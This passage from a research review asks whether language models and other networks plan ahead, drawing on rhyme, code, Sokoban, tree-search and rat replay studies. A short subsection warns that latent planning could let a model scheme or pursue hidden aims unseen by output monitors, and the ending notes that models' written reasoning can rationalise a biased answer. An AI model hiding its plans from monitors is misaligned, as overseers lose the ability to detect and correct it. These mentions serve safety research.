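The information that a model moves to the line break might represent a specific word, such as "rabbit", or only a copy of the sound that the next line has to match, so moving it there doesn't show that the model has chosen an ending.

In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. The path from the last word through these heads to the line break accounted for about 90% of the effect of patching the break, while patching the MLPs there had no effect. This suggests that the model is copying information from the last word, since attention heads move information between positions. The model may still choose a word in later layers, or when it reaches the end of the line.

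Steering between two words with the same rhyme can distinguish planning a particular word from planning only a rhyme sound. Maar and colleagues tried this with "night" and "light" after a first line ending in "tight". Both words rhyme with "tight", so a change in the required sound could not explain a shift from one to the other. Steering at the line break changed the probability of a word by up to 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and up to 50 in Gemma 3 27B. This is probably the study's best evidence for a planned word, but it comes from one prompt. The researchers also built the steering vector from a handful of first lines that strongly suggested "night" or "light", so it may have encoded a subject as well as a word.

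Steering towards whole rhyme families worked much better than steering towards a particular word. A model may therefore fail a test for a particular word but pass one for a rhyme family. This explains part of the disagreement between Maar and colleagues, who found planning in every model they tested, and the studies of small models described below.

### Small models and the last moment before the rhyme

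Éric Jacopin's *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* tried to reproduce the Claude experiment on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In a typical four-line prompt, the first two lines rhymed "night" with "light", the third ended in "about", and the fourth stopped before its last word, at "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words like "out" and injected one for "around", repeating this separately at each token of the prompt. The probability of "around" rose to 46% when the intervention was at the final token, but stayed near one in 20 million when it was at any other token.

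The first version of the paper presented this as a replication of Claude's planning site, but a correction in July 2026 withdrew that part of the claim. In these models, the final token of the prompt controls the rhyme, and further experiments showed that the line break has no influence on it. The correction calls the final token a "commitment site" instead.

This evidence is much weaker than the Claude result. The model has only the rhyme word left to write, so an injection at the final token affects the very next word. Hanna and Ameisen require a more distant target, with words in between that could prepare for it. The effect was also rare. In 95 of the 136 combinations tested on Gemma, the injected word was most likely when the injection was at the final token, but its probability reached 10% in only nine combinations and stayed below one in a million in 98.

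*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports a larger test of the line break in small models, with 444 pairs and 8,640 complete lines. None of the features injected at the line break changed the rhyme, at any strength, although the same features did change it when injected just before the rhyme word. An injection at the line break almost always determined the first word of the new line, but its effect disappeared before the end. The paper concludes that these models choose the rhyme when they write it, but notes that a plan could exist in a form that the features do not capture.

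That conclusion is compatible with successful steering at the last word of the first line, because the steering could work by changing the cue. It fits less well with the regeneration results, which suggest that the rhyme influences even small models before they reach it, though subject matter might explain those results instead.

The studies conflict more sharply over methods. Before turning to features, Jacopin tried six other methods on Gemma 2 2B, including steering vectors and activation patching, and none made the model produce the chosen word. The first version of the paper concluded that planning could not be detected without features. But Maar and colleagues used very similar steering vectors to change rhymes in every model they tested. The corrected version of Jacopin's paper limits its claim to the six methods it tested.

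The two studies intervened at different positions and counted success differently. Jacopin added the vectors at the end of the prompt, where the model could still read the old rhyme from the previous line, and counted a success only if one chosen word became the most probable. Maar and colleagues changed the rhyme where the model reads it and counted any word in the rhyme family as a success. The failures therefore don't show that planning is encoded in a special way.

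### Improvised verse and planned code

Nainani and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B to complete the couplet about the carrot. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes and makes sense. They found no feature at any word of the line that met their definition of planning. Some active features represented sounds, and others represented compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so they classify the line as improvised.

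The researchers applied the same procedure to short Python programming problems, using the first 60 that the model could solve. The model planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and the other 36 received neither label. In one planned case, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, written `x[1]` in Python. It wrote a comma after the name of the list so that it could add the instruction to sort by `x[1]`. When the researchers suppressed features for "1", it closed the bracket instead, never wrote the "1", and failed the test.

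In another, less convincing example, the model had to find the *n*th tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with *n* layers. It used the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6, and the researchers report that it was planning for the "2" as early as the word "find" in the instructions. But a language model reads from left to right, and "find" comes before the words that name the number, so the model's activations at "find" cannot depend on which formula it will need. Suppressing a feature there did remove the "2", so the feature met the definition, but it cannot have been a plan for this formula at that position. The researchers acknowledge a related problem, that some features had one future token among their top ten and nine that seemed unrelated to the task.

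Nainani and colleagues also tested the base version of the model on the 24 problems they had classified. It solved all 11 problems that the instruction-tuned version had improvised, but only seven of the 13 that the instruction-tuned version had planned. On the tetrahedral problem, the base model had features for both "2" and a minus sign, and wrote a wrong formula. When the minus-sign feature was suppressed, it wrote the right one. On a problem about arranging digits into the largest number, the base model was planning to write "max", while the instruction-tuned version was planning to sort the digits. They infer that instruction tuning improves a model's choice of target without creating the ability to plan. The sample is small, and the planned problems may simply have been harder.

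### Size, training and prompts

Within a model family, larger models are more likely to plan, but size alone does not predict which models do. Control over the rhyme moves to the line break in Gemma 2 9B but not in the larger Gemma 3 12B, and in Gemma 3 27B but not in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Nobody has explained these differences. Jacopin suggests that the number of layers matters, because candidate rhymes persisted to the output in Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) but faded in Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers). However, the two models also differ in training and design.

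Planning also varies by task. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model prepares for a noun one word ahead but does little to prepare for a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model learns to plan for one task at a time, once it has no simpler ways left to improve. Ordinary training does little to encourage planning, because if the model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the model can go on to predict "accountant". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output must continue from its early mistakes, as the Sokoban networks did, so it may learn to plan more.

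The effect of instruction tuning is less clear. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on their measures of rhyme planning. But in the Qwen-3 family, base models were slightly better at choosing "an", while instruction-tuned models were much better at choosing "is".

Prompts also affect what a study can find. The base version of Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when Jacopin gave it a single line, but rhymed 78% of the time after an example couplet with a different rhyme. Ma and Rui supplied the first few words of the second line, so the model could not use those words to prepare for a rhyme.

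All these models are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how often the leading models plan. The last column of the table below uses each group's own definition, except in the rows for the small models tested with injected features.

| Models | Method | Position | Result | Criterion met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 models, 1B to 32B (Maar and colleagues) | Steering vectors and regeneration | Last word of the first line | Rhyme changes in all; lines lead back to their rhyme more often than chance | Successful planning, if subject matter does not explain the regeneration result |
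| Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B (Maar and colleagues) | The same | Line break | Nearly as effective as at the last word | The same, with better evidence that the model moves the rhyme |
| Qwen-3 14B, articles (Hanna and Ameisen) | Suppressing and boosting features | Last word of the prompt | Features for the noun help to cause "an" | Latent planning, one word ahead |
| Qwen-3 8B and 14B, couplets (Hanna and Ameisen) | Suppressing and boosting features | End of the first line | New rhyme in up to 40% of cases; line no better suited to it | Forward planning only |
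| Gemma-3-27B (Ma and Rui) | Probes and patching | Line break | Other rhyme in up to 63% of cases with a patch in one layer | Causally active planning site |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B (Ma and Rui) | Probes and patching | Line break | Rhyme readable, but patching has almost no effect | Planning-compatible representation only |
| Gemma-2-2B, carrot couplet (Nainani and colleagues) | Suppressing features | Every position before the rhyme | "Habit" features matter only at the last word | None; improvisation |
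| Gemma-2-2B, code (Nainani and colleagues) | Suppressing features | Varies by task | 13 of 60 problems planned, 11 improvised | Planning, in 13 problems |
| Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B (Jacopin) | Suppressing and injecting features | Final token of the prompt | Strong control over the next word in a few cases; line break inert | None; the target is the next word |
| Small open models (*Planning or Improvisation?*) | Injecting features | Line break | First word of the line changes, rhyme does not | None |

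## Must a planner have a goal and compare ways of reaching it?

Most of the rhyme studies identify a target by checking which word the model later writes, but a word the model had merely forecast would pass that check too. Requiring the representation to influence the output does not rule out forecasts, because people also act on forecasts. Someone who expects rain takes an umbrella, but rain is not their goal. If planning requires a goal, researchers need a way to distinguish goals from forecasts. They also disagree about whether a system with a goal must compare several ways of reaching it.

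### Goals and forecasts

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1963) distinguishes expressions of intention from estimates of the future by how a speaker would justify them. "I'm going to miss the train" is an estimate if the speaker justifies it by pointing to the clock, but an expression of intention if the reason is that an old enemy will be on board. This test is hard to apply to a neural network. A language model will answer if someone asks why it wrote a line, but its answer may not reflect the computation that produced the line.

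Another of Anscombe's examples avoids the difficulty. A shopper fills a basket from a list, while a detective follows and writes down what goes into it. The two lists may end up identical, but if the basket doesn't match the list, the shopper corrects the basket, while the detective corrects the list. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* calls this a difference in "direction of fit".

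Training adjusts a language model's predictions to fit text that somebody else has written. When the model writes, its predictions become the text. The same "rabbit" features could therefore be part of a forecast when Claude reads a couplet and part of a goal when it writes one.

Many forecasts fail the requirement that a representation help cause what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses a worker who is paid to pump water into a house's cistern and keeps pumping after realising that the water is poisoned. The worker foresees the poisoning and causes it without aiming at it. Foreseeing it does not help cause it, because the worker would have pumped just as much without knowing about the poison.

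Some forecasts, however, cause what they represent. A nervous dancer who expects to fall may stiffen up and fall as a result. The expectation causes both the fall and the stiff steps that make it more likely. This closely matches the structure that Hanna and Ameisen require for latent planning, yet the dancer was not planning to fall.

### Blocking the usual route

If something kept the dancer from falling, the dancer would not look for another way to trip. The dancer would grab a handrail if there were one.

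In 1890, the psychologist William James proposed recognising minds by their persistence in pursuing an end. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card and never go around it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if a wall stands between them, he climbs it or finds another way. Romeo changes his path to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings follow a fixed path whether or not it reaches the magnet.

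This contrast suggests an experiment on networks. Researchers would find a state that seems to represent a target, block the step that usually leads to the target, and leave another route open. They would then observe both the state and the steps that follow.

| Representation of the target | Steps after the block | Best interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Change, and reach the same target | Goal |
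| Changes to fit the new course of events | Lead somewhere else | Forecast |
| Stays the same | Stay the same, and miss the target | Fixed routine, like the filings |

The other route must be one the network could plausibly find, because a sensible planner gives up a target it can't reach and would then look like a forecaster. Researchers should also repeat the experiment with the target's representation deleted. If the network still takes the detour, some other state is responsible.

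A single detour is weak evidence of a goal. James describes experiments in which physiologists put acid on the right knee of a headless frog. The frog wiped it off with its right foot, and after they amputated that foot, it often used the left one. Some of the physiologists concluded that the frog's spinal cord acted for a purpose, but a second reflex that operates when the first fails would have produced the same movement. A network can also have backup mechanisms, so tests should use varied obstacles unlike those in its training.

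The experiment can also separate an end from a means. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", Claude usually completed "His hunger was like a starving" with "habit". The line still rhymed with "grab it", so the rhyme seems to be the end and "rabbit" one means of reaching it. But "habit" was already active at the line break, so it may have been a ready fallback, like the frog's other foot.

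Researchers could test whether "rabbit" can be a goal in itself by changing the words and leaving the features alone. They could start the second line with "His hunger made him", which rules out the usual phrase. If Claude then ended the line with "hop just like a rabbit", that would suggest it was aiming for that word. If the line ended in "habit" instead, Claude was probably just aiming to rhyme.

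### What it takes to represent a target

Before running such an experiment, researchers must establish that a state represents the target at all. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, and a way to test each:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property. A probe has to predict it on inputs that the probe has not seen before.
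- Use: the network uses this information in its task. Researchers change the activations so that probes become less certain about the property, while keeping the predictions of probes for other properties roughly the same. The output should get worse.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about the property. Researchers take an input on which the network fails and change the activations so that probes read the correct value. The output should improve.

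The output must also change in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If researchers remove information about whether the subject is singular, the two verbs should become about equally likely. A switch to "was" might lower the model's score, but it would not show that the model had been using that information.

To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. This could be because BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing its activations to represent "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

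Information alone cannot determine what counts as an error. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a person who reaches left for an object on the right because they are wearing prisms that shift what they see. This person's internal states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's. The mistake only becomes apparent in how the person uses those states.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions much like the first two but rejects the third. It argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains success or failure by itself, so a test for representation need not include the possibility of error. A network can represent a noun correctly and still fail because of a fault elsewhere.

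The third condition is also hard to apply to goals. If the property is "the word that will end this line", a state is wrong whenever the line ends differently. That standard suits a detective's record of what a shopper buys, but the shopper's own list isn't wrong just because the shopper comes home without butter. For a goal, a better property might be "a word that would complete the couplet". A state that encoded "rabbit" after a line ending in "night" would then be wrong, and changing it to "light" should produce a rhyme. Bush and colleagues came close to this kind of test when they took Sokoban levels that a network had failed and added a missing step to its plan. The network then usually solved the levels.

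A state can meet all three conditions without being a goal. A chess player's expectation of the opponent's reply carries information, affects the player's move and can be mistaken. Harding's conditions can establish that a network represents a future event, but something like the blocked-route test is needed to show that the network is trying to bring the event about.

### Networks with a stated goal

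Researchers can avoid guessing a network's goal by stating one in the task. Men and colleagues gave two seven-billion-parameter language models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, an arrangement of coloured blocks, a goal arrangement and a plan with the colours missing. After extra training on such problems, the models completed 61% and 63% of the hardest plans, which had six steps.

To find what the models relied on, the researchers scored each attention weight by multiplying it by how much a small change in it would change the model's error. The description of the goal scored high at all six steps, as did the most recent steps of the plan. This suggests that the models kept using the goal description rather than using it only at the start and then following a routine.

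At the first step, a probe could predict the sixth step with an accuracy of 0.51, far above random guessing among six colours. But the last step has to complete the goal described in the prompt, so the probe may have needed little more than that description.

Men and colleagues also hid the colours in all earlier steps from the model's attention and then revealed one step at a time. Revealing only the second step raised the probability of the correct sixth step by 0.24. They take this as causal evidence that the model is not greedy, meaning that it does more than prepare for the next step. But the experiment changed the model's access to past steps, not its representation of future ones, and even a greedy model would need past steps to compute where the blocks are now.

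A smaller network provides much better causal evidence. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer to find paths through trees. Each tree had 16 nodes, and the prompt listed its connections in random order, followed by a goal and the root, where the path had to start. The network wrote the correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees, without writing out any other reasoning.

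In a smaller tree, for example, A leads to B and C, B leads to D and E, and C leads to F and G. The path must go from A to E.

1. The first layer adds each node's parent to the activations at that node's place in the list. It also copies the goal, E, to the position where the network is about to write.
2. The second layer finds the connection that ends in E and copies its starting point, B.
3. The third layer does the same for B and finds A.

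The path starts at A, so the network writes B. It works out each later step by starting again from the goal. This is backward chaining, and with six layers the network can climb five levels this way.

The researchers tested this account by replacing the output of each layer's attention head with its output for another tree. The two trees had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal, so the swap should have made no difference if the head's role was to supply that node. They scored the result as

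(*L*<sub>scrubbed</sub> − *L*<sub>random</sub>) / (*L*<sub>model</sub> − *L*<sub>random</sub>)

where *L* is the error of the altered network, of random guessing and of the original network. A score of 1 means that the swap did no harm. For paths of up to five steps, the score was close to 1.

For longer paths, the network also chains backward from other nodes, stores the resulting partial paths at positions that are no longer needed, such as those of commas, and then joins them. Replacing the stored paths had no effect on paths of up to four steps but a large effect on those longer than five. The network also has a cruder method, which favours any next node that isn't a dead end, regardless of the goal. The same network can therefore plan in some trees while partly guessing in others.

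A transformer can also do backward chaining in its written output. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn to find paths in trees if it writes out its steps. To get from the root to the goal, it first writes the path from the goal back to the root and then reverses it.

### One route or several

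In the small tree, the network climbs from the goal and never reaches C. A node can have several children but only one parent, so there is only one path up from the goal. The network uses the goal to choose each step but has no alternative paths to compare. Whether this counts as planning depends on whether planning requires comparing alternatives.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) describes good planners as "branch-aware", meaning that they keep several plausible futures open and compare them before committing to one. This is standard practice in engineering, where a controller may simulate several courses of action, begin the best one and then repeat. This comparison also fits James's criterion, which required a choice of means as well as an end.

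The argument for this strict view is that a target can guide every step and still be a bad target. In the small Sokoban level, pushing the box to the right looks as good at first as pushing it down. A network that extended only the route to the right would have a goal, a represented future and steps that followed from it, but it would lose the level. To choose the other route for a reason, it must be able to detect that the first one fails. Otherwise, its choice of route may be just habit, even if everything after the choice looks like planning.

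On the lenient view, planning requires only one goal that shapes the steps. Men and colleagues define planning as working out a series of actions that turns an initial state into a desired one, which doesn't require comparing alternatives. Someone in a valley with only one road out can still plan a journey. People also tend to stop comparing options once they have decided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an intention involves a commitment and is more than the strongest of several desires. A traveller who has chosen a destination still has to work out when to leave and what to pack, and seems to be planning even without reconsidering the destination.

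Under the strict view, whether a procedure counts as planning could also depend on the puzzle. If backward chaining counted as planning only when there was more than one route to the goal, adding a connection to the tree could turn the same procedure into planning. A defender could reply that a planner needs only the ability to compare routes when there is more than one. That requirement is more reasonable, but the tree experiments can't test it because every tree has exactly one correct path.

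The lenient view is the better account of planning in general, since someone who follows the first route that comes to mind has still planned, though badly. The strict view describes search, which matters if we want to know whether a system can recognise a bad plan and drop it.

### Information about a path not taken

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small language models to find paths from a fixed start to a fixed goal through graphs of numbered nodes. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy, with no nodes in common apart from any shared endpoints. The paths had four nodes in the short version and six in the long one, including the start and the goal.

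Instead of using probes, they trained a separate network to compress large groups of activations into a single code from a fixed set. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated the mutual information:

*I*(*A*; *B*) = ∑<sub>*a*,*b*</sub> *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))]

Here *p*(*a*, *b*) is how often codes *a* and *b* occur together, and *p*(*a*) and *p*(*b*) are how often each occurs overall. The result measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. With two equally common codes on each side, the result is 1 bit if the codes always match, about 0.28 bits if they match 80% of the time, and 0 if they match half the time. The compression discards detail, so the researchers compare values only within an experiment and do not treat them as a direct measure of planning.

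The researchers first compared the model's activations while reading the graph to its final-layer activations while writing each node. In the short version, the early activations carried more information about the second node after the start than about the first. A model that worked backward from the goal, as Brinkmann and colleagues found in trees, would show this pattern. But the researchers also suggest that the list of connections may simply leave less uncertainty about the node next to the goal. When the models continued sentences from an artificial grammar, by contrast, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens.

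To look for signs that the model represented alternative paths, the researchers took puzzles it had solved and measured how much information its early activations carried about the other correct path, which it did not write. They divided this by the amount of information the activations carried about the decoy.

| Training | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: accuracy | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: accuracy |
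|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Predict several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the models kept more information about the unused solution than about the decoy. It is less clear that they evaluated it as an option. Chaining backward from the goal would pass through both correct paths and could leave traces of each without comparing them. The two paths are also the same length, so neither is better. Since the researchers did not intervene on the activations, the result meets Harding's information condition but not the use condition.

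The blocked-route test would suit these puzzles. Researchers could disrupt the model's representation of the path it was about to write and leave its information about the other path intact. If the model then wrote the other path, it would have used that information to reach the same goal. To test for comparison as well, researchers could make one path longer and reward the model for choosing the shorter one.

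### Chess, Sokoban and rhyme

In chess, the rook's move to h4 is a means, and checkmate is the natural candidate for the goal. Leela dropped the knight sacrifice when a change to the board spoiled the mate, but this isn't evidence of a goal, because Jenner and colleagues had selected the altered boards for that effect. A better test would block one mate and leave another that is equally quick. Cruz's positions with two forced mates come close to this test, and Leela sometimes chose neither mate. Nobody has shown that Leela compares alternative lines with each other.

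The evidence of a goal is strongest in Sokoban, where the network kept the same destination for a box and found another route to it after researchers blocked the planned one with a wall. The network's candidate routes also compete, which may satisfy a modest version of the strict view because the outcome depends on more than one candidate. It does not satisfy a version that requires an estimate of how good each complete route is.

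Whether writing a rhyme counts as planning depends on the model. Claude had two candidate rhyme words active before it wrote the line, but it could have settled on one without comparing the lines they would produce. In the Qwen-3 models, there is little sign that the rhyme shapes the earlier words, so there is little reason to say that they plan whole lines, even on the lenient view.

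## Should planning be judged by internal computation or by behaviour?

These conclusions about chess, Sokoban and rhyme depend on what researchers found inside the networks. Those findings would be irrelevant under a behavioural criterion, so the two approaches give different answers for a system that acts like a planner but seems to do no planning inside.

### A table of stored moves

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation. Its programmers have listed every conversation of that length in which one side's replies all make sense. At each turn, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line. Its replies are always sensible, but Block argues that it has the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking.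 He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

A similar machine could imitate planning, and a small one would be easy to build. Three blocks can stand in 13 different arrangements. To build a tower with A on B and B on C, a machine needs only a stored list with one move for each of the other 12. If C is on A, the move is to put C on the table. If all three blocks are on the table, the move is to put B on C. The machine succeeds from any starting arrangement, and if someone knocks a block off the tower, it looks up the new arrangement and continues. A behavioural criterion counts this as planning, but an internal criterion does not, because the machine never represents a later move or the finished tower.

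A slightly larger machine is harder to exclude. Suppose the machine also reads a description of the goal, and its table covers all 156 pairs of different starting and goal arrangements. It now represents a goal it has not yet reached, and that representation determines every move, but it still only looks up answers. Block's argument is therefore a good reason to look inside a system, but researchers need to find out how the system gets from a represented goal to its steps, as well as whether the goal shapes them.

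Better tests of behaviour can expose some agents that only appear to plan. Block describes a player called Jones who faces two grandmasters at once, playing White against one and Black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in the other game. Jones's moves may belong to deep plans, but a game against a single opponent would reveal that the grandmasters made those plans. Testing the table machine on any arrangement of three blocks would not expose it, because its table covers them all.

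*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the conversation machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than the nature of its processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. A comparable reply about planning would be that the table machine fails when given a fourth block. But its builders could extend the table, and people's planning also has limits.

Size is a more serious problem. Block considers an estimate that the conversation machine would need about 10<sup>1500</sup> stored conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe, and replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. Logical possibility is enough to refute a definition of intelligence as a capacity for certain behaviour, but it is less relevant to real networks. Ten blocks have almost 59 million arrangements, so a table for every start and goal would need about 3.5 quadrillion entries.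 A language model that solves problems with hundreds of blocks therefore cannot be using such a table.

This argument relies on the system's size as well as its behaviour. Block points out that anyone who requires a system to avoid such an explosion is already judging partly by internal processing. Ruling out a lookup table also doesn't establish that the system looks ahead. A system can solve every block problem with a short rule: put all the blocks on the table, then build the goal towers from the bottom up. It can follow this rule without considering what any move will lead to, though it will waste some moves. If the goal is A on B on C and B is already on C, the system will take B off and put it back before adding A.

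### Plans that could escape notice

Internal computation also matters for safety. Hanna and Ameisen warn that latent planning could let a model scheme, or pursue hidden aims, without alerting monitors that read its output. Nainani and colleagues are similarly concerned about models that pursue unintended goals or conceal their reasoning. A behavioural test might reveal such a plan only after the model had acted on it.

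The prospect of an early warning is a strong reason to search for plans inside networks, but a weaker reason to define planning by what researchers find there, because the warning would be just as useful if planning were ultimately a matter of behaviour.

### Goals as patterns in behaviour

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argues for starting from behaviour. He says people predict one another by adopting the "intentional stance". They treat someone as a rational agent, work out what that agent should believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively really has beliefs and desires.

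In one of Dennett's examples, Mrs Gardner learns by phone that her caller will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine. Someone who overhears her can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle of wine. Martians who could calculate the motion of every particle could predict this too, but only by tracing every turn and near-collision on the way. They would miss that a different route would probably have led to the same result. The blocked-route test checks for the same kind of pattern, in which different steps lead to the same end.

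Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, adds that a real pattern must allow a shorter description than a list of every detail. A picture made of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits to transmit dot by dot. If it shows five black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. In the same way, "it is taking the box to that target" may summarise a long series of moves, including detours.

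The test does not count every system as a planner. Dennett notes that saying a lectern wants to stay where it is predicts nothing that people didn't already know. Similarly, for the model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6, saying that it is aiming for 20 predicts nothing beyond the rule that it adds two each time.

A behavioural criterion also allows for different mechanisms. Dennett compares this to an engine, in which many devices can serve as the spark plug. Some language models copy information about a rhyme to the line break, while others read it from the previous line. A criterion that required a planning site at the line break would treat these models differently even if they prepared for their rhymes equally well.

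Block accepts that it would be chauvinism to deny the intelligence of Martians who behaved as intelligently as people but processed information differently. He claims only that certain kinds of processing, such as looking up stored replies, do not count as intelligent. His argument supports an internal criterion that excludes such processes, but not one that requires a particular mechanism.

Another worry is that internal criteria apply only to networks that researchers can read. Hanna and Ameisen had tools for finding features in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They tested the 32-billion-parameter model only on its behaviour, so their results don't show whether it plans by their own definition. A defender could reply that a network can plan even if nobody can detect it, just as a person can have a viral infection that nobody can test for. This reply works for Hanna and Ameisen's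 definition, which covers any representation with the right effects, but less well for Nainani and colleagues' definition, which refers to the features that a particular kind of tool isolates. Retraining the tool could change the features, and therefore whether the network counts as planning, even if the network stayed the same.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. Dennett holds that an internal state is a representation only because of its role in regulating behaviour, but he also thinks that rich behaviour severely limits what the internal states can be. A simple thermostat's mechanism could just as well control the water level in a tank. If the thermostat could also see people shivering, buy fuel and check for draughts, its internal states would suit almost no other job. Dennett expects some version of the theory that brains store beliefs in a language-like code to prove correct.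 But he insists that this would be a separate discovery, and that someone can doubt the code without doubting the pattern in behaviour.

### The precedent of rats

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about rats for more than a decade. The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, contains place cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular location. When a rat pauses, place cells for other locations sometimes fire in quick succession and trace a path, a pattern researchers call replay.

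Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded up to 250 hippocampal place cells at once in each of four rats. In a square arena two metres across with 36 wells, the rats alternated between finding chocolate at an unpredictable well and returning to a "home" well, which moved each day. When a rat paused away from home, its place cells fired in sequences that traced paths across the arena in about a tenth of a second. These paths ended at the home well more often than anywhere else, and they matched the rat's next route better than its last one. This was true even in the first 19 trials of each day, when every trip home had a new starting point. If the rat was about to go elsewhere, the paths matched that route instead.

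This is planning under the loosest internal criterion. But Pfeiffer and Foster only recorded the activity. They cite experiments that used electrical stimulation to interrupt the bursts that accompany replay, and these showed that the bursts matter for some kinds of memory. Interrupting all replay cannot show that replaying a particular path causes a rat to take it. To show that, researchers would need something like activation patching, in which they replace the replay of one path with the replay of another.

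The home well was also a place where the rats had repeatedly found food, so replay of it could have been a memory of past reward. In *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021) designed a task to separate memory from planning. One of a maze's eight arms gave a large reward until the rat had collected it between 4 and 15 times, and then the reward moved to another arm. Before each choice, the rat had to wait for up to 20 seconds, which gave it time to plan. Replay during this wait favoured arms that had been rewarded in the past and places the rat had not visited recently. Rats were neither more nor less likely to choose an arm after replaying it.

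A planner can imagine a path and reject it, so representing a path can also make a planner less likely to take it. *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* (2023) describes a rat in a maze with a shock in one arm. The rat twice replayed the path up the shock arm and then chose the safe arm. It might have been deliberating, but most replay in that experiment occurred at the reward site between trials, and the paper describes this replay as unlikely to underlie route planning.

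Memory of past reward doesn't easily explain why replay in the open arena also matched routes that led away from home. Replay may help more with finding a new route across open ground than with choosing among eight familiar arms. Later results suggest that its role varies:

- Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that people replayed possible future paths more when planning was more useful. After learning the result of a choice, they replayed paths they had taken less often in the recent past.
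- *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays* (2025) describes four rats that took time to adjust to a change in rewards. Replay predicted their choices on the second day, just before their preference switched, but not on the first.

*The hippocampus as a generative model* suggests that replay may improve an animal's later behaviour without determining its next choice. If so, a test based only on the next choice would miss part of what replay does.

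Theorists have also modelled hippocampal replay both as planning and as recall. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (2024) compares replay to an artificial network that pauses to simulate routes. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro, 2026) reproduces many findings with a model in which each memory calls up others from a similar context, without ever calculating which action would be best. A path decoded from neural activity can therefore look like a plan even if recall produced it.

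The main lesson for artificial networks is that researchers needed a new behavioural task to interpret an internal signal. They also disagreed about the function of replay, not about whether rats can plan. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports that animals can take new routes to a familiar goal without a working hippocampus. If researchers had defined planning as hippocampal replay, they would have had to deny that these animals were planning, whatever routes they took.

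### When the plan is in the text

When a language model reasons in writing, its plan may be in the text rather than in the activations of any single forward pass. Maar and colleagues quote a 2024 argument by Kambhampati and colleagues that a system that takes constant time to produce each token cannot do principled reasoning on its own. Written reasoning weakens this argument, because a model can spend more tokens on a harder problem and build on what it has already written.

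The one-layer transformer that finds paths through trees is a simple case. In the small tree where A leads to B and C, and B leads to E, it first writes the path backwards, "E, B, A", and then forwards, "A, B, E". While writing backwards, it only has to find the parent of the node it has just written, so its activations never need to hold the whole route. The network and its text together meet the internal criterion, because the text holds the later steps and the model uses them to choose the first. A researcher who examined only one forward pass at a time might therefore miss the plan. The text has the same function as the memory that the Sokoban network carries from move to move, so it would be arbitrary to count only the memory as internal.

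Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written plan by editing the plan. If they changed "B" to "C" and the model was relying on the text, it would continue with C's parent, A, and then give the wrong path "A, C, E". If it still gave "A, B, E", it must have got the route from something other than the edited text.

A model's written reasoning does not always produce its answer. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models biased towards a wrong answer often wrote explanations that rationalised it, and Chen and colleagues found the same in newer reasoning models in 2025. Maar and colleagues, who cite the 2023 study, interpret this behaviour as latent planning. On their account, the model already represents the wrong answer internally and writes reasoning that leads to it.

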